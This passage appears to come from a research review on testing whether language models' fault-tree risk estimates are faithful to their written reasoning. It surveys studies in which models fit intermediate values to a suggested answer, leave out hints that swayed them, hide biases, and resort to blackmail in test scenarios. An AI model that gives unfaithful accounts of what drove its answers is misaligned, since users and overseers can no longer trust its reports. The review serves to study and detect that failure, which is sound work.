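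Activation patching supported the same account. The model mostly followed changes made in the middle layers, roughly 5 to 19, but not changes made in earlier layers. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers detect a conflict and the model then switches to a different causal pathway. If so, a text edit can make a step look unused when the model normally relies on it.

However, forcing a model's attention is itself an intervention, and it didn't always give such clear results. With attention forced, the model often produced near-random numbers on the first addition step and followed the edit less on the copying step. A model can also correct an edited value more easily in addition than in risk estimation, because in addition the prompt determines the right answer.

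In the experiment, changing only the first 511 altered the next result 9.4% of the time, changing only the second altered it 21.1% of the time, and changing both altered it every time. A tester should therefore find and change every earlier mention of a component, including any in the hidden reasoning. If the generator's 0.10 appears in both the reasoning and the printed tree, editing only the tree leaves two conflicting values, and the model may use the old one.

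### Text the model would not have written

An edit may have little effect because it doesn't fit the reasoning before it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches*, using scenarios where reasoning models sometimes resort to blackmail. They inserted sentences that might discourage it, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models had almost no effect. When the researchers resampled from the same point in the reasoning until the model itself wrote a sentence with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger and sometimes eliminated the blackmail entirely.

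Sentences that the same model had written in other runs had almost as little effect as the handwritten ones. Instead of taking a value from another run, a tester should therefore restart the model from the text just before the component and use a value it writes there. If the model never assigns the generator a value above 0.20 in 100 attempts, 0.30 is outside its usual range, and a low response to 0.30 is hard to interpret.

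An edited number is less likely to clash with the surrounding text than an edited sentence. But models often justify a component before giving its value, and a failure probability of 0.30 reads strangely after "the generator is well maintained".

### Three other ways to change a component

The tester can avoid some of these errors by changing the component in a different way.

The tester can **edit the evidence** by changing the generator's trial record in the prompt, as in the forced-answer test, but letting the model write a new tree. The model then has no conflict to repair. This tests whether the total depends on the generator's record, but not whether it does so through the written component.

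Crossing the two kinds of edit separates the routes:

| Generator's record in the prompt | Generator in the tree | Total if the model uses the tree | Total if it uses the record directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 10 | 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 3 failures in 10 | 0.30 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 1 failure in 10 | 0.30 | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| 3 failures in 10 | 0.10 | 1.6% | 3.5% |

Only the last two rows distinguish the routes, but they also bring back the conflict that can trigger a repair. Using both rows at least shows whether the model follows the prompt or just gives the lower number.

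**The tester can use values the model sampled.** They restart the model many times from just before the component and group the runs by the value it writes. The preceding text is identical, so the value varies only by chance, and the tester can compare the groups like the arms of a randomized experiment. This measures how much the total responds to values the model would use. However, those values may be close together. Changing the generator's value from 0.10 to 0.20 changes the implied total only to 2.6%, so the test needs more runs.

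**The tester can tell the model to take the value as given.** An instruction such as "assume that the generator fails to start 30% of the time" removes any reason to reject the number. The test then shows whether the model can and will calculate with a value it receives, which is what an engineer exploring scenarios wants to know. It doesn't show how the model reached its original total, but it is a useful control. If the model can't produce 3.5% even when told to use 0.30, a low ratio in the ordinary edit test may only reflect poor arithmetic. Such instructions had inconsistent effects in the experiments by Somov and colleagues, so the model may not obey.

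### How many runs a small risk needs

Random variation between runs can hide an edit's effect or be mistaken for one. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) deals with this by running each original and altered prompt ten times and keeping only prompts where at least 70% of the original runs agree. That works for discrete answers, but a model that alternates between 1.6% and 1.7% would fail the filter even though its estimates barely differ.

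Published figures for how much forecasts vary between runs are hard to apply to rare events. Cao and colleagues ran their odds-based system five times on 50 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and found an average standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points with GPT-5.4. A spread of 4.1 points is 0.16 in log-odds around a forecast of 50% and 0.46 around 10%. For the vaccine store, 4.1 points would be more than twice the risk. The tester should measure the spread in log-odds from a batch of unedited runs on the actual question.

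Suppose the generator edit should take the total from 1.6% to 3.5%, and the tester wants to know whether the model goes that far or stops at 2.0%. In log-odds the two outcomes are 0.57 apart. The number of runs needed in each arm is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × σ² ÷ d² ≈ 21 × σ² ÷ d²

where σ is the standard deviation of single totals and d is the difference to detect, both in log-odds. The 1.96 keeps the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference.

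| Spread of single totals (σ) | Runs per arm to tell 2.0% from 3.5% | Runs per arm to tell 2.0% from an unchanged 1.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 19 |
| 0.4 | 11 | 74 |
| 0.8 | 42 | 294 |

With a spread of 0.4, eleven runs with the edit and eleven without are enough to show that the model's estimate stopped well short of 3.5%. Showing that the estimate moved at all takes nearly seven times as many runs. The 3 in the table is too few in practice, because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread.

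If the model rounds to whole percentages, more runs will not reveal a difference between 1.6% and 2.0%, since both become 2%. The prompt should ask for at least two significant figures.

### What a high or low ratio supports

A response ratio near 1 is evidence that the model will update the total by about the right amount if someone corrects a component of the kind tested. It doesn't establish that the original components produced the original total. Evidence for that has to come from a test that leaves the text unchanged, such as patching, or from forced answers that differ clearly from the total the model gives after writing its tree.

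A ratio near 0 means that the model can't be relied on to update the total after someone edits the tree. The ratio alone doesn't show whether the original tree was also unfaithful. There is strong evidence that it was if the model calculates correctly when told to use the new value, but its total doesn't depend on values it sampled itself and its later text shows no sign of repair. If the tester has tried only one large edit and the model wrote "Wait" in half the runs, the low ratio is better evidence that the model rejected the edit than that it had ignored its own 0.10.

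## Testing whether the components were chosen to fit a total

Suppose the manager adds a sentence to her question about the vaccine store, saying that a colleague expects the risk to be about 10%. The model now writes 0.40 for the long power cut, 0.40 for the backup failure and 0.60 for the failed rescue, which multiply to 9.6%. Without that sentence, it wrote 0.20, 0.162 and 0.50, which multiply to 1.6%. The evidence about the grid, the generator and the staff is the same in both cases. Unless the difference is chance variation between runs, the colleague's number changed the model's component estimates.

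The earlier tests mostly miss this failure. Recomputing the total gives 9.6%, as it should. If a tester changes the power-cut component back to 0.20 and lets the model continue, the model can multiply the numbers again and give 4.8%, for a response ratio of 1. Activation patching may succeed too, because the model may really have multiplied its components to get the total. The problem arose earlier, when the model chose those components. A forced answer with the colleague's sentence still in the prompt would probably be near 10%, but that match could also have innocent explanations.

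The tester can detect fitted components by asking for each one in a separate conversation that doesn't mention the total. If the answers return to about 0.20, 0.16 and 0.50, something in the longer conversation raised the original components. To find out whether it was the total, the tester has to change only the total.

### Planting a total

The planted-total test has five steps:

1. Choose several totals on both sides of the model's usual answer, such as 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 15%.
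2. For each run, draw one of them at random and put it in the prompt, with a statement that a random-number generator produced it.
3. Ask for the tree and then the total, and record every component.
4. Collect the same number of runs with no total in the prompt, and ask for each component in a separate conversation as well.
5. Compare the components across the planted totals.

Drawing the planted number at random ensures that it has nothing to do with the store. A number the tester picked by judgment might reflect something the tester knows about the store.

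Psychologists call the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate *anchoring*. They measure it with an index that divides the change in the estimate by the change in the planted number. For a risk, the tester can compute it in log-odds:

anchoring index = [logit(total after high number) − logit(total after low number)] ÷ [logit(high number) − logit(low number)]

The index is 0 if the model ignores the planted number and 1 if its total moves just as far. Suppose the runs for two of the planted totals average out as follows:

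| Planted total | Long power cut | Backup fails | Staff do not rescue the stock | Model's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 1.6% |
| 0.5% | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 1.2% |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 2.4% |

The index is 0.71 ÷ 2.35, or 0.30. Between the last two rows, the total doubles because the estimate for the backup failing rises by a factor of 1.54 and the estimate for the rescue failing rises by a factor of 1.30. The estimate for the power cut doesn't change, perhaps because the prompt includes a record of past power cuts, which gave the model less freedom to change that number.

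A planted 5% could also pull the components toward itself, so that the model writes smaller numbers just because it has seen a small one. All three components in this tree are above 0.05, so that effect would lower them, whereas fitting their product to 5% would require raising them. They rise in the table, which points to fitting.

Fitting can be hard to see in any one component. If the model raises each of the three numbers by a fifth, to 0.24, 0.19 and 0.60, an expert might accept all of them, yet the total rises from 1.6% to 2.8%. With a spread between runs of 0.4 in log-odds, the tester would need about 64 runs per arm to detect the change in the power-cut component but only 11 to detect the change in the total. The tester should therefore look at the total first and use the components to explain it. Fitting is even harder to see in the components of a longer tree, because each one can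 move less to produce the same change in the total.

### Telling fitting from deference

A colleague's estimate can be good evidence. If the colleague inspected the store last month, the model should move its estimate toward 10%. It may be right to raise the components too, since the colleague may know that the generator is in poor condition. A shift in the components therefore doesn't by itself show that the model did anything wrong.

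Keeping the number the same while changing its source separates the two. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* uses this design on 50 factual questions. Each prompt contains a number that is too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, and attributes it either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a "reliable reference source". The anchoring index for the reference source minus the index for the generator measures how much the model's response depends on the source. According to the paper, ignoring both sources is reasonable if the model can already answer the question correctly.

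For the vaccine store, the tester could attribute the 10% to a random-number generator, to a colleague who has never seen the store, and to the engineer who inspected it. A model that defers sensibly would barely change its components for the generator, change them slightly for the colleague and change them a lot for the engineer. If it writes 0.40, 0.40 and 0.60 in all three cases, it is fitting its components to whatever total it sees.

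Prediction market prices are the clearest example of a number that a model should defer to. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the market price or crowd forecast was the most powerful single input for questions that had one. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), a study of markets on which words company executives will say in earnings calls, found that forecasts were better calibrated when the model treated the market probability as a baseline to evaluate. Both studies used real prices, so neither can show how far a model would follow a wrong one. Measuring that would require replacing the price with a random number, and there seems to be no published effect size from such an experiment.

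Even when deference is reasonable, it weakens the tree's support for the total. If the model raised its components because the colleague expected 10%, the manager might read the tree as independent confirmation of the colleague's view and count it twice. She can avoid this if the model writes that it raised the backup's failure probability because of the colleague's estimate.

### How far planted numbers move estimates

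Published anchoring effects range from none to almost complete adoption of the planted number. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B and found a median anchoring index of exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. People with partial knowledge usually fall in between, but the study did not find that middle range in the model.

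A risk estimate probably belongs in the missing middle. A model has some information about how often generators fail, but its only information about this particular generator comes from the prompt. The index for a fault tree could therefore take almost any value, and it could differ between components of the same tree.

Accuracy does not necessarily protect a model from being swayed by a planted number. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted planted numbers when they were confident, even if their own answers were wrong, and followed them when they were unsure, even if their own answers were right. This is discouraging for risk estimation because good estimators are often unsure.

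The evidence is less clear on whether better models are more resistant. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) tested 11 models and found that larger models and those that reason before answering were less susceptible. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found less anchoring in reasoning models, in simulated price negotiations. But Lou and Sun found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models, even when the models reasoned step by step or were told to ignore the number. In *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), the effects on six open models were mostly in the expected direction but varied widely in size.

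Some of this disagreement may come from how the experiments were designed. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) crosses nine models with different system prompts, planted numbers, ways of presenting those numbers, questions and outlier rules, which gives 2,430 versions of what is nominally one anchoring experiment. A researcher who runs only a few versions could reach a different conclusion from a colleague who runs others. A tester should choose the wording and the outlier rule before seeing any results, and present the planted total in more than one way.

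When the number is mentioned also matters. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026), a single "Are you sure?" often led Claude to drop its recommended price for the suggested one, even when the suggestion was implausible. ChatGPT was more cautious. The same could happen with a fault tree if the manager mentions the 10% only after she has seen 1.6%. The tester would then have two trees from one conversation and could see which components changed.

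These studies measure how far a single number moves, so they don't show whether a model that had to write a decomposition would change its components to match it.

### A calculation that ran backwards

The best direct evidence of fitting comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for five times the cosine of 23423, which it can't compute, in a prompt where the user suggested the answer was 4. The model worked back from 4 to an intermediate value of 0.8.

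The researchers used a simplified copy of the model to trace how it got 0.8. The copy was built from *features*, patterns of activation that represent recognizable concepts. In the trace, features for the suggested "4" and the coming multiplication by 5 fed into features for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. With the angle in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 looks like a rounded result.

A trace through a simplified copy is only a hypothesis about the real model, so Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the features in the model itself. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved its answer away from 0.8. In what amounts to a planted-total test, they also changed the suggested answer, and the model's written reasoning consistently ended at the new one.

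The same treatment had no such effect on an easier problem. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, it correctly found that the square root of 64 is 8, whatever answer the user suggested. The model fitted the intermediate value to the suggested answer only when it couldn't calculate that value. This agrees with the results for gpt-oss-120B and suggests that the components of a fault tree most likely to be chosen to fit a total are those the model has to guess.

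This is one artificial example from a small model, and Lindsey and colleagues already suspected what they would find. Their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and it could not explain why the model attended to the user's answer. The example shows that fitting can happen, but not how often.

### Reasoning written for a fixed answer

An experiment can also set the answer before the model writes any reasoning. The paper version of *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* does this by adjusting a model's activations to push it toward a wrong answer. In some of the resulting explanations, the model invented false premises that supported the answer. In others, the premises did not support the answer and were often false too. Only the first kind resembles a tree fitted to its total, because recomputing the total would expose the mismatch in the second.

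Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, had five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters state each answer before explaining it. Their method, MATCHA, inserts words or word fragments chosen to disrupt the explanation without changing the answer. After the insertions, the models gave a correct answer with wrong reasoning on an average of 3.7% (Qwen 2.5) to 13.7% (Llama 3) of the questions they had originally answered correctly. When the researchers instead altered the model's internal representation of the question, the averages ranged from 5.8% to 15.2%.

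Much of this effect remains when the insertions are random. On one set of math problems, random insertions led Llama 3 to produce wrong reasoning with a correct answer in 10.0% of cases, compared with 14.7% for the full method. These figures rely on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weak judge by current standards, to identify wrong reasoning.

The examples are also mixed. In one, the model wrote "Sophocles" where it should have written "Sophist", which let it reach the correct answer, much as a fitted component would. In another, DeepSeek-R1-7B first answered that three children have 16 balloons, then counted 18 and pointed out the mismatch instead of fitting its reasoning to its answer.

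Because the models answered first, MATCHA can't show how often a model fits its components when it writes the tree before the total. The tester can still use the answer-first format as a control by openly asking for a tree that comes to 5% and recording which components the model changes. If a planted 5% changes the same components in the same proportions, fitting becomes a more likely explanation.

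A measure in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) would not work for fault trees. It calculates how much of a model's uncertainty about an answer disappears once the model is given the reasoning, and treats a disproportionately high score as a sign that the reasoning encodes the answer. But a fault tree's components determine its total, so they remove nearly all the uncertainty about it, and a tree would get the same score whether its components were estimated independently or chosen to fit the total.

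### When the target is the model's own preference

A model can fit its reasoning to an answer that nobody suggested. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X north of Y?" and "Is Y north of X?" In each pair, the correct answer to one question is yes and the correct answer to the other is no. Each model answered every question ten times, in separate conversations and with written reasoning.

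Some models answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. For example, when asked whether ZIP code 94531 is west of 95148, Gemini 1.5 Pro supported a yes in two of ten answers by stating that ZIP codes rise from west to east. When the two codes were swapped, it supported a yes in three of ten answers by stating that they rise from east to west.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions. Accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, the model had to lean toward yes or no on that type of question, and it had to do worse on the question whose correct answer went against that leaning. A language model then sorted the unfaithful pairs by what had changed between the two arguments. A pair can belong to both of the last two columns or to neither.

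| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Of these, altered facts | Of these, switched arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% | 51% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 67% | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 76% | 28% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | 99% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (no instruction training) | 3.25% | 73% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 36% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% | 88% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 14% | 8% |
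| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% | 68% | 22% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% | 92% | 8% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% | 92% | 23% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% | 100% | 15% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of thinking | 0.25% | 78% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% | 100% | 0% |

The percentages in the last two columns mean little for the bottom seven models, which had at most about two dozen unfaithful pairs each. Models that reason before answering did well, although more thinking did not help Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It more often declined to answer for lack of information when it had the smaller thinking budget, and sometimes invented reasons for a yes or a no when it had the larger one.

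Altered facts most closely resemble components chosen to fit a total. For example, a model might give a film different release dates in two answers, with each conclusion following from the date given. But Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a question might affect which date the model recalls, and that the date might then determine the answer rather than the reverse. They have some evidence against this. In a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, the model kept its facts and changed only its argument. In Llama 3.3 70B, the best probe of activations from before the model began to reason also explained about two-thirds of the variation in how often it said yes to different types of question.

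The method transfers easily to fault trees, although all these models are now old and a yes-or-no comparison is very different from a fault tree. The tester can ask in one conversation whether the store's risk is above 5% and in another whether it is below 5%, and request a tree each time. If the model answers yes to both and puts the generator at 0.40 in one tree and 0.10 in the other, it may have chosen that value to suit the answer.

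A model could also fit its tree to a memorized figure for similar stores. The tester can't plant or remove that figure, but fitting to it should affect how the components vary from run to run. If the model chooses the factors of an AND gate independently, the variances of their logarithms sum to the variance of the total's logarithm. If each of the three factors has a standard deviation of 0.30 on the log scale, the total should have one of about 0.52. If the total's is only 0.10, high values of one component are offsetting low values of another, as they would if the model were choosing components to fit a fixed total.

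This pattern could also appear when the model did not choose the components to fit a total. The model might take "a long power cut" to mean four hours in some runs and twelve in others. A twelve-hour cut is less likely, but the generator is more likely to run out of fuel during one, so the two components would move in opposite directions. The tester can rule this out by defining every event in the prompt.

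## Looking for influences on the total that the decomposition leaves out

A tree can also leave out something that affected the estimate. Suppose the manager's prompt includes four documents: a log of power cuts, the generator's test record, the staff rota, and a police report about a theft from the clinic's pharmacy last year. The model writes the usual tree, which covers only power cuts, and puts the risk at 1.6%. When the tester removes the police report and asks again, the estimate falls to 1.1%. The report raised the estimate, but no branch mentions the theft. If the manager fits a better lock, she can't tell from the tree that the estimate should change.

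### Removing one document at a time

The previous tests changed a component or planted a total. This one treats everything in the prompt as a possible influence:

1. Collect about 30 runs with the full prompt and record every component and total.
2. Remove one document, leave the rest alone, and collect the same number of runs.
3. Compare the average totals in log-odds, and check whether the difference is larger than ordinary variation between runs would produce.
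4. If the total changed, find out which components changed and whether the model mentioned the document.
5. Put the document back and repeat with the next one.

The fall from 1.6% to 1.1% is 0.38 in log-odds. If single totals vary with a standard deviation of 0.4, about 24 runs in each arm will detect a change of that size 90% of the time. Testing ten documents, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by ten, which raises the requirement to about 38 runs per arm.

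If the model's total still equals the product of its components, the theft must have affected at least one of them. Suppose the chance of a failed rescue was 0.50 with the police report and 0.35 without it. The model may have taken the theft as a sign that the staff are careless. That might be a reasonable inference, but a reader who sees only the 0.50 can't tell that it depends on a theft.

| Document removed | What changes | Likely explanation |
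|---|---|---|
| Generator's test record | The generator component, and the total with it | The tree describes this influence correctly |
| Generator's test record | The total, through the failed-rescue component | The tree puts the influence in the wrong place |
| Police report | The failed-rescue component, with no mention of a theft | An omitted influence affected a component |
| Police report | The total, but no component | The model did not compute the total from the tree alone |
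| Either | Nothing | The document had no detectable influence, or another document contains the same information |

The last row shows a weakness of removing documents one at a time. If the staff rota also mentions the break-in, removing the police report may not change the total. The tester can check for this by starting with no documents and adding one at a time. If adding a document to an empty prompt changes the total, but removing it from the full prompt does not, another document probably contains the same information.

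Removing a document also makes the prompt shorter, which could change the estimate by itself. As a control, the tester can replace the police report with an irrelevant memo of the same length, such as one about parking.

### How often models mention a hint they used

Research on omitted influences began with exam questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how, in 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers or an answer attributed to an authority figure. These features systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning did not mention them.

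Young reports that the 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues used six types of hint in multiple-choice questions and found acknowledgment rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation can still be incomplete. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they still mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

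Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and found much higher acknowledgment rates, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that changed its answer, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the criterion for acknowledgment was broader, and the model itself may have changed. The overall rate for influential hints also depended on the scoring method. It was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge and 82.6% with a combination of keyword rules and three other judges. None of these rates can be applied to fault trees.

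The differences between types of hint are more useful:

| Hint in the prompt | Share of influenced answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

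The two hints that models mentioned least involve social pressure or consistency. The prompt for a real risk estimate is much more likely to contain an earlier estimate or a colleague's opinion than a stolen answer key.

Models also mentioned hints far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Keywords are a crude measure, and some of the gap may be due only to the answers being short. But the manager usually sees only the printed tree, so the tester should search the reasoning and the tree separately.

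*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This could happen if the hint made the model examine one option more closely and the model then found good reasons to choose it. This argument is weaker for a fault tree, because people use the tree to work out how the risk would change under different circumstances.

### Three tests on medical questions

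*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi et al., 2026) reports three tests of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

In the first test, each model gave up to five reasons for its answer and supported each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time in the question with "[REDACTED]" and asked it again. Only 10% to 12% of the redactions changed the answer.

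The researchers take this as a sign that the stated reasons often did not drive the answers. But exam questions often contain redundant clues. In their example, they redacted "recurrent bacterial infections" from the description of a baby, but the next sentence still said he had been in hospital several times because of bacterial infections. A doctor who had relied on the redacted phrase would give the same answer without it.

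Their other argument is that redactions more often corrected a wrong answer than spoiled a right one. For ChatGPT, the rates were 31% and 5%, but it originally got only eight of the 100 questions wrong, so the 31% comes from very few cases. Redactions lowered accuracy overall for all three models, as would be expected if the quoted evidence was useful. (The main text gives Claude's loss as one percentage point, but the appendix gives it as eight, which its other figures also imply.) The comparison also used a single baseline answer, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

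In the second test, the prompt began with three worked examples whose correct answer was always option B. The models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time, and no explanation mentioned the position of the answers. This omission was not a sign of unfaithfulness, because there was almost no influence to disclose. A tester should always establish that something changed the estimate before criticising a decomposition for leaving it out.

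The third test added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B." When the hint was wrong, the models chose the suggested answer 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell from around 90% to between 13% and 26%. ChatGPT and Gemini never acknowledged the hint. Claude acknowledged it in 51 of 100 cases but followed it equally often either way. When the hint was right, Claude never mentioned it.

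If models mention a piece of evidence mainly when it conflicts with the rest, testing them only with false evidence will make them look more open about what influenced their risk estimates than they are. However, the models in this study had only two to four sentences for their reasoning, and the researchers searched for acknowledgments using fixed phrases, which could miss subtle ones.

### Influences that nobody planted

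Researchers planted all these hints, so they knew what to look for. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for influences that nobody had planted. Seven models acted as loan officers, recruiters and admissions officers. Another language model read 30 of the applications for each task and suggested details that might affect the decision, such as an applicant's religion or the formality of the writing. The software then wrote two versions of each application, one with the detail and one without, and counted how often the decision changed in each direction. It reported an influence if the difference between the two counts was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and the model making the decision cited the detail in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

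Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about religion, and it mentioned religion in neither explanation. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it rejected the application and as a concern outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when it approved it. The equivalent in a fault tree would be a model that reads the same test record in two runs but puts the generator's failure probability at 0.10 in one and 0.30 in the other because of a detail unrelated to the generator.

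Over 2,500 applications, Claude approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Across all the tasks, the method reported influences of 1.5 to 6 points, so it needed that many applications to detect them. Small influences on the vaccine store would be just as hard to find. Detecting a shift of 0.1 in log-odds would take about 340 runs per arm if single totals vary by 0.4.

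To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to favor certain applicants and hide that it was doing so. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly left out all 40 that the model stated openly. However, it can only find influences that a person or model has proposed. It also depends on changing one detail without changing others, and the researchers' quality check rejected 42% of the proposed details because changing them also changed others.

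*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) describes a way to find candidate influences without guessing. The method removes each word of the prompt in turn and measures how much this changes the probability of the model's original response. It looks for words that have a large effect even though the model predicts that removing them would change nothing. This takes only one pass through the model per word, but the tester needs access to the model's probabilities. Removing a single word may also leave the meaning intact, so the tester should then remove whole sentences or documents.

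### Removing news articles from a forecaster's prompt

Sarfati and colleagues ran the evidence tests that come closest to testing a risk estimate. They used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a smaller version of the forecaster that produced their forced-answer results, and gave it up to about five news articles with each question. They removed one article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions, making 1,303 removals in total, and averaged the stated probability over three runs of each prompt.

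They also measured how much the written reasoning changed. For each question, they compared the three original pieces of reasoning with one another to see how much the wording varied by chance, then checked whether the reasoning produced without the article differed from them by more than that.

Changes in the stated probability were only weakly related to changes in the reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.215. In 460 cases, removing the article moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those cases (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance.

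The true share of hidden influences could be higher or lower, because the measure of how much the reasoning changed compares words and characters. Replacing "likely" with "unlikely" could reverse an argument but would barely affect the score, while rephrasing the same argument could affect it a lot.

Three runs per prompt also leave the forecasts noisy. Suppose single forecasts have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, the figure Cao and colleagues found for a different system. The difference between two averages of three runs would then exceed five points about one time in seven, even if the article had no effect. So in some of the 107 cases, the removed article may have had no influence on the forecast, and the reasoning correctly stayed the same.

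A five-point threshold would be useless for the vaccine store, because removing a document could reduce the 1.6% risk to zero without reaching it. The two probabilities may also refer to different answers, as with the forced answers, whereas the store's total always refers to the same loss.

### Adding false articles

Sarfati and colleagues also added evidence, using Claude Sonnet 4 to write one misleading article for each of 489 questions. A language model then judged whether the forecaster's reasoning cited the article.

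| Response to the false article | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Forecast influenced, article cited | 81.2% |
| Forecast influenced, article not cited | 2.5% |
| Forecast not influenced, article cited | 14.7% |

The forecaster was easily misled, but its reasoning left out the false article in only 2.9% of the questions where the article influenced the forecast.

Sarfati and colleagues warn against comparing that 2.9% directly with the 23% for removals because the rates have different denominators. The 2.9% is a share of questions, while the 23% is a share of individual removals that moved the forecast by more than five points. The two rates therefore don't show that models hide real evidence eight times as often as false evidence.

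The two tests also define silence differently. Reasoning counted as silent after a removal if its wording changed no more than usual, but after an insertion only if none of the three runs cited the article. A model could therefore cite a real article in every run and still have its reasoning count as silent in the removal test, because the wording changed little once the article was gone. Counting single runs instead of questions raises the rate for insertions from 2.9% to 3.8%.

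The articles also differed. Claude wrote each false article to mislead the forecaster on a specific question, so it was probably more conspicuous than an ordinary news story that overlapped with several others. A fair comparison would insert and remove the same articles and use one definition of disclosure for both.

For the vaccine store, the tester could add a false report that the last fuel delivery was contaminated. A faithful tree should show a higher probability of fuel failure and a matching rise in the total. If the model cites the report but raises the chance of a long power cut instead, it has disclosed the influence but misdescribed its effect.

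### Reading the shift from the activations

Sarfati and colleagues had also trained a probe to predict from the forecaster's activations whether its answer would be correct. The probe scored a correct answer higher than an incorrect one about 75% of the time. They then checked whether the probe's score changed when they removed or added an article.

The probe's output usually shifted with the forecast. Across all 1,792 removals and insertions, the size of the probe's shift had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the size of the change in stated probability, and the two moved in the same direction 84% of the time. In the 107 cases where the reasoning hardly changed, they still moved in the same direction 78.5% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The probe's average shift in those cases was 0.065, compared with 0.088 in other cases where the forecast changed by a similar amount.

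The researchers contrast the 0.565 with the 0.215 for the written reasoning, but only the first figure includes the insertions. If false articles tended to cause larger shifts, including them would have raised the correlation.

"Lie detector" is too strong a name for the probe, which estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. The model's stated probability estimates the same thing. Removing a helpful article should lower both, so it's not surprising that they move together. Their agreement suggests that the change in the forecast reflects a change inside the model, but it doesn't show which article the model relied on or how the article affected the answer.

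The probe's result also doesn't show that the forecast depends on the activations the probe reads. To test that, a tester would have to change those activations directly and see whether the stated probability changed. The probe has to be run on both versions of the prompt, so it can't identify an omitted influence from a single answer. For a fault tree, a probe for each component would be more informative than one for overall correctness, because it could show whether the police report had changed the model's internal estimate of a failed rescue.

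### Asking the model what its estimate depends on

Asking the model in advance which factors will matter would take much less work. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*. They define a *crux* as a factual question on which a model's runs disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. They asked models to predict the cruxes of 59 college basketball games and 15 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and compared the predictions with the cruxes they found by contrasting pairs of completed forecasts.

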